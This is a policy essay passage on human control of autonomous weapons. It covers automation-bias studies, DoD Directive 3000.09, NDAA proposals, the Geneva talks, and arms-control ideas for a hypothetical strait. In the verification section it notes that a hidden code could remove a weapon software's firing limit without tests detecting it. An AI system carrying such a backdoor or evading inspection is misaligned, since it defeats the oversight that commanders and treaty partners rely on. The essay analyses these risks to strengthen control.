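Patriot's job in the war was to defend against ballistic missiles. It engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in view of some 60 batteries, even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody. The board recommended giving operators more control, although it accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks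 would require a largely automatic system.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its specific permission. Hawley thinks this "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission. Iraq happened not to fire any more ballistic missiles at the batteries.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Hawley recalls a general asking how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise reliably under those conditions. He writes that Army officials would say a system was under human control when that meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

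In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to a machine's advice. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Most then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe its source as well tested or still in testing.

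People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may make people more willing to defer to it, although some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. People who had identified every aircraft correctly in practice changed 18% of their answers after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who had got every one wrong.

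In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could reveal the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those are percentages of all trials in these rounds, including the ones where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

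Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would be a serious problem, but the figure is doubtful. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should be about 520 rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who kept their answer in those rounds were not rejecting the advice.

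The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as good judgement. Outside the laboratory it often would be, although the Patriot crews of 2003 had also heard that their system was reliable. In the experiment, the label had no connection with whether the advice was right.

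The results are encouraging about training, but they come from students at a screen with nobody's life at risk. The two surveys were also three years apart, and cadets may differ from civilians in ways unrelated to military education. The experiment also didn't test whether people notice a threat when the machine gives no warning. An operator with a veto would similarly have to notice, without a warning, that a system was about to fire in error.

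### Approving, vetoing and setting limits

A person can approve each of the system's actions, veto actions it is about to take, or set its limits beforehand. What happens when the person is too late depends on which of these methods is used.

| | Approve each action | Hold a veto | Set limits beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person is too late | The system does nothing | The system acts | The system acts within its limits |
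| Pace at which it works | Minutes or longer for each decision | Tens of seconds, if the person is already watching | Any pace |
| Main weakness | Fast attacks get through, and approval can become routine | Attention lapses | Nobody foresees every situation |

Either approval or a veto could work against the slow missile in the first table. The 28 seconds the operator needs are too long for both against the fast one, and requiring approval would mean losing the ship, so the captain has to decide beforehand which contacts the system may shoot at. A veto can work at a somewhat faster pace if the operator only has to spot an obvious mistake, such as an interceptor heading for a friendly helicopter he has been following for ten minutes.

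Approval also fails when there are too many decisions, even if none is urgent. Suppose a careful check of a target takes 30 minutes. A thousand targets a day would need 500 hours of work, or about 63 officers on eight-hour shifts. Kahn and colleagues report that one American unit used the Maven targeting system to do work with 20 people that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 did nothing but check a thousand targets a day, they would have less than ten minutes for each. That might be enough time to check a tank in open desert, but not a building whose record is years out of date.

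Control depends on more than the time officers spend on each target. Early reports said that Israeli officers had only seconds to check each target that Lavender proposed. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the important factor was how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. If so, commanders made much of the judgement before any officer looked at a name, and giving officers more time per target would not have changed the standard they were applying.

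### Does fast advice leave leaders anything to decide?

In *Governing Acceleration*, an opinion piece in the Oxford Political Review, the student Anisha Mohammed argues that AI can make formal authority meaningless without removing it. Software sorts the information and presents a few options with confidence scores. A leader may still refuse them, but disagreeing starts to look reckless and waiting incompetent. Officers and officials then build their routines around quick answers. Mohammed wants governments to restore some delay through compulsory reviews at key steps, fixed waiting periods for the riskiest decisions, and separate teams whose job is to challenge the software's advice.

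Faster information could also give leaders more time. Suppose a prime minister has eight hours to answer an ultimatum, and her staff used to spend six of them gathering facts. If software does that work in ten minutes, she has almost eight hours to think instead of two. But her staff may expect an answer in two hours and ten minutes, because two hours of thinking was always enough, so whether she gains any time depends on who sets the deadline.

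A compulsory delay may lead to deaths when an incoming missile sets the deadline, but a minister can change a deadline that comes only from a staff's target for daily strikes. Mohammed offers no measurements of how often leaders give way to fast advice, and the West Point results suggest that at least some trained people resist it. But no cadet had to justify a delay to an impatient general. That pressure is central to Mohammed's argument, and an experiment could test its effect by having a senior officer ask for the answer.

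### Deciding early

Relying on earlier decisions is easiest to justify when events are fast but fairly predictable. Scharre writes that people can control an autonomous system by accurately predicting what it will do where it is used, and by correcting it when it goes wrong. When correction would come too late, control depends mostly on prediction. Scharre thinks the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable in limited, controlled settings, but expects more complex weapons to be harder to predict.

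A late human decision can also be a bad one. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's position, so he gave permission to fire. His men hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants people to make such decisions in close combat, where a figure at a window may be hanging out washing or aiming a rifle, though he would let AI point out contradictions in the evidence. He accepts that weapons which choose their own targets may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing.

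The prime minister's strait is an intermediate case. Few other things look like a missile skimming the water at 900 metres a second, so a captain can reasonably let the ship shoot one down without human approval. But merchant ships and airliners also use the strait, and a person should assess a slow contact climbing out of an airport. The captain could use automatic mode for fast, sea-skimming missiles and require approval for slow, climbing contacts, provided the radar can reliably tell them apart.

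Early decisions also determine how much time people have later. Crowe said that Aegis's long-range radar normally gives a crew more time to think, but that much of this extra time is lost near an airfield. He still supported sending such a ship to the Gulf because it was the best defence against Iran's shore-based missiles. An admiral who moves a patrol farther from an airport may improve the captain's judgement more than a better screen would.

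The F/A-18 case shows how easily people can lose track of an early decision. A ship should therefore display its current mode wherever somebody can give an order that would make it fire, and the words "get ready" should never make it fire. The navy can also measure how much time crews need, by inserting false tracks into drills and recording how long tired crews take to reject them. If one crew in ten needs 70 seconds and the system fires after 65, the veto will come too late at least one time in ten, even when everyone is paying attention.

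## What do current rules require, and could rivals share them?

The US Department of Defense (DoD) sets out its policy on weapons that choose their own targets in Directive 3000.09. The current version, DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from 2012.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It is still autonomous if an operator can veto its attacks, so a ship's gun in automatic mode counts even while somebody watches it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. A specific group could be a particular flotilla, but not "any frigate of that class".

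Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't define "appropriate". In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the phrase does not require manual control. A person has to assess the surroundings and decide to use the weapon, which can then operate by itself. An officer who sends an armed drone to search an empty stretch of sea for two hours could meet this standard without seeing what it hits.

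The rule on time and place is more precise. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that fit what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator "before continuing the engagement". Suppose a captain sends a drone to attack uncrewed boats inside a ten-kilometre square for 30 minutes. If the drone reaches the edge of the square while chasing a boat, it must break off or get operator input, and if jamming has cut its radio link, it can only break off.

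The geographic limit comes close to an escalation threshold because it can keep a weapon on one side of a line. But the directive lets the commander decide the size of the area, and it covers any limit on the number of shots only under the general term "operational constraints".

Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times, joined by the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The reviewers check the weapon's legality, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and the plans for testing it against an enemy who adapts. Before approving it for service, they also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly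 if it acts in unintended ways.

Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. These systems may fire only at equipment and must still meet the general requirements on testing and human judgment. The exemption makes sense for a well-understood weapon such as a gun that shoots down missiles, but it also means that some of the fastest weapons get the least attention from senior officials. A crewed ship's system that also fired back at launchers on the shore would probably need the review, because the exemption is for intercepting attacks.

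In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the requirement for human judgment. Under the defence law for 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. A flash war would be over long before the notice arrived, but lawmakers could see whether waivers were becoming routine.

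### Has the directive changed?

President Trump's order of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon ninety days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon's directives website still has the January 2023 version. If the Pentagon changes the directive, an earlier law requires it to brief Congress within 30 days.

Tan (2026) thinks the Pentagon's definitions need an update because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, seems more concerned with speed. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, he wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" (AI that does not quite do what its users want), as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues.

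A directive is an internal department order, so a defence secretary can loosen it without a vote in Congress. Some senators therefore want to write the directive's main rules into law.

### The Senate committee's proposal

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill, approving it by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The system would have to give them enough data to monitor it, and it would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

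The bill would also require the Pentagon to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one repository, and would ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it was not trying to slow the armed forces down.

The repository may be the most valuable of these measures for preventing escalation. Nobody has fought a flash war, so near misses are the best evidence of how one might start. But the reports help only if somebody acts on them, as Knight Capital's unheeded e-mails showed. The fail-safe is less useful at machine speed, because a crew with 12 seconds to deal with a fast missile gains little from the right to take manual control.

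The nuclear ban covers the decision to launch but not the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid in a separate bill. It also does not prevent software from giving a president a false warning of incoming missiles.

The bill would have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that these weapons work as expected against a realistic enemy. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

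None of these rules had become law by early December. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 in favor of taking up its bill, but the motion needed 60 votes (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate still had only its committee's version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The House version separately requires the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*). In early December the House was preparing a new text, so the directive remained the main rule.

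### A new command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations across all the services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A four-star officer would lead it and bring the services' separate drone programmes together.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. Creating a combatant command takes an act of Congress, and the Senate committee's bill provides for such a command. But according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not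 act.

The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. As Vincent quotes it, the mission does not mention escalation or political control. A single headquarters could still help with both by checking that every unit runs the same software, keeping the list of which weapons have received a new order, and giving the secretary one person to call when he wants all the weapons to stop. But officers whose mission is to build drones quickly may not do this work unless told to.

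### What happened in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They met in Geneva for five days in November 2026 to decide, among other things, whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

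Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted binding rules. They argued that the existing laws of war were not made for machines that choose targets. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. According to the legal news service Jurist, Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that any talks must weigh humanitarian concerns against the needs of defence.

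Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed over the last two days of the conference. Most states had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, its supporters had replaced "protocol" with "instrument", hoping to bring in Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning, the text still included a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. On Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

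A group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. The states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, who favours such rules, thinks Russia and the United States got what they wanted, because either can still veto a treaty at the end.

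That seems right, and Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty will have to pursue it outside this convention. Governments have done this before, negotiating bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make the weapons less respectable, but it would not bind the countries most likely to face each other with large automated forces.

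### Do these rules limit escalation?

The directive aims to reduce the chance of an "unintended engagement", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. This aim is sensible but omits most of the ways the prime minister could lose control of her strait.

| What happens in the strait | What the directive would do |
|---|---|
| A drone chases a boat out of its assigned area | Require it to break off or ask |
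| Two fleets fire only at whatever attacks them, and the fighting grows | Little, since every target was an intended one |
| Surveillance drones and radars set each other off | Nothing, since it excludes unarmed drones |
| Cyber defences retaliate against each other | Nothing, since it excludes cyber operations |
| A mine sinks a ship during a ceasefire | Nothing, since it excludes mines |
| Planning software recommends destroying the harbour | Nothing, since the software is not a weapon |

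Other American rules cover some of these cases, and the directive could help more with the second than the table suggests. It instructs testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which they could do by running a weapon's software against a simulated enemy that fires back, though they would have to guess the enemy's rules. The directive also requires weapons to act as their commander intends. If the prime minister's wish to avoid a war has reached the admiral as a limit on place or duration, a weapon that ignores the limit breaks the directive. However, nothing in the directive ensures that the admiral receives such a limit.

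The Geneva talks had a similar focus. One draft would have had states "specify" and "codify" international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit suffering in war. Those rules apply to each attack separately, so an exchange can escalate even if every attack is lawful. Some of the proposed rules might still slow escalation as a side effect. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. In RAND's wargame, the first human deaths were a turning point, so such a ban would help keep a crisis from crossing one of its most important thresholds.

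### Why software limits are hard to verify

A limit on how quickly or how far automated forces may respond would deal with escalation directly. Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose one version, a treaty for a shared circuit breaker. Each government would want to know that the other was keeping to the limit, and Fujimoto and Benz explain why this is harder to check than it was with missiles.

A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. Both sides could check how the detector worked and agree on what a reading meant. Nobody has an equivalent test for what an AI system will do. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside these systems, but Fujimoto and Benz think the methods for doing so are not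 yet good enough to persuade all the experts, let alone two rival governments.

Inspectors could try testing a system instead. Suppose both navies in the strait promise that their software will never fire more than four offensive missiles without a new order. Inspectors who ran 3,000 simulated battles without a breach could be about 95% confident that the software breaks the limit less than once in 1,000 battles, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. To show that it breaks the limit less than once in 100,000 battles, they would need about 300,000 simulated battles without a breach.

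Even then, the tests would show only how the software behaves in battles like the simulated ones. A programmer could add a secret code that removes the limit, and the tests would not find it. The navy could also install a different version the same evening. A digital fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from a program, can show that a file has not changed since the inspection, but it can't show that the ship's computer is running that file. Inspectors would have to come back on board to check that, and a navy at odds with its neighbour is unlikely to let them.

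Inspection also reveals secrets, because an enemy who reads the software learns its limits and how to fool it. And AI changes much faster than diplomats negotiate, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, so a treaty might describe systems that both sides have already replaced.

They suggest that governments start with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. These are more likely to succeed between rivals because some concern behaviour that the other side can see, and others are promises that a government would want to keep even if nobody were checking.

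### Human control of nuclear weapons

A promise of the second sort already exists. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement includes no definitions, inspections or penalties, and neither government could easily find out if the other had broken it.

The statement may hold anyway, because no leader has much to gain from letting software start a nuclear war. For the same reason, it changes little, since both governments probably meant to do what it says already. It is still somewhat useful, because an American general who proposed automating a launch decision would now be asking a president to go back on his country's word. The Senate committee's ban would turn the American half of the statement into law.

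The statement does not cover conventional weapons, where governments are more tempted to hand decisions to machines. The two countries have been less willing to commit even to principles for these weapons. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a non-binding declaration, but the United States and China did not.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

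The best precedent for rules about visible behaviour is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972. For years their ships had followed each other closely, cut across each other's bows and sometimes collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days.

The agreement set rules for how captains should behave when they met, but did not limit how many ships either navy could have or where they could sail. Captains had to keep clear of each other's formations, signal what they were about to do and give notice of exercises that could endanger shipping. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships, or shine searchlights on each other's bridges. The rule on searchlights came ten years after the incident involving the submarine B-59 that Vasili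 Arkhipov recalled.

The agreement needed no inspectors, because a captain can see a gun pointing at him. It also gave the two navies an annual meeting where officers could complain to each other in private, without a diplomatic row over every near miss. Incidents became less common, though the rules could not stop a government from causing one deliberately. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The American ships were passing through waters the Soviet Union claimed, and Moscow regarded this as a provocation.

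Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021 that governments negotiate a similar agreement for autonomous systems. One is needed because the old rules rely on captains who can understand and answer signals. A captain who gets no answer from an uncrewed boat cannot tell whether it is lost, broken or about to attack. The agreement would have to specify what the machine should do and whom the captain can call. These rules for the strait are invented, but they show what each government could check.

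| Rule | Can the other navy check it? | Why a government might keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed boats stay 500 metres from crewed ships | Yes, by radar | The other navy can respond to a breach by doing the same |
| Each ship may have only one foreign surveillance drone nearby | Yes, by counting | It wants fewer drones near its own ships |
| An officer answers for every uncrewed boat within two minutes | Yes, by calling | The other side is less likely to sink the boat by mistake |
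| Navies announce exercises that use automatic defences | Only that an exercise took place | It doesn't want anyone to mistake the exercise for an attack |
| Software fires at most four offensive missiles without an order | No, until the fifth | Its leaders want to control their own navy |

The second rule, a limit of one drone per ship, would break the loop in which drones and radars keep multiplying, because the number of drones would stop rising once every ship had one. Neither navy would have to reveal its software, and each could see within minutes if the other broke the rule.

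Keeping to a distance limit depends on the machine as well as its owner. If jamming pushes a boat off course, the boat may enter the forbidden 500 metres even though nobody meant it to. The agreement should therefore set out what happens after a breach, such as a warning call before anyone fires. A crew that has already lost sailors to an explosive boat would have good reason to worry, and may not be willing to wait for an answer.

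The 1972 agreement was written for navies at peace. Rules like these could make a first shot less likely but would do little once two fleets had started fighting.

### Hotlines

Rival governments would need to be able to talk quickly in a crisis. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had sometimes taken hours to arrive. A hotline requires no verification, but it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

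A call between leaders could not stop an exchange that lasts 35 seconds, but it could affect whether a second one follows, because they would then have minutes or hours to find out what the first one meant. They would lose less of that time if they had agreed beforehand that the first message should cover which systems fired, whether a person ordered it, and whether they have stopped. A government might lie about whether a person gave the order, but the other side's radar would show within minutes whether the firing had stopped.
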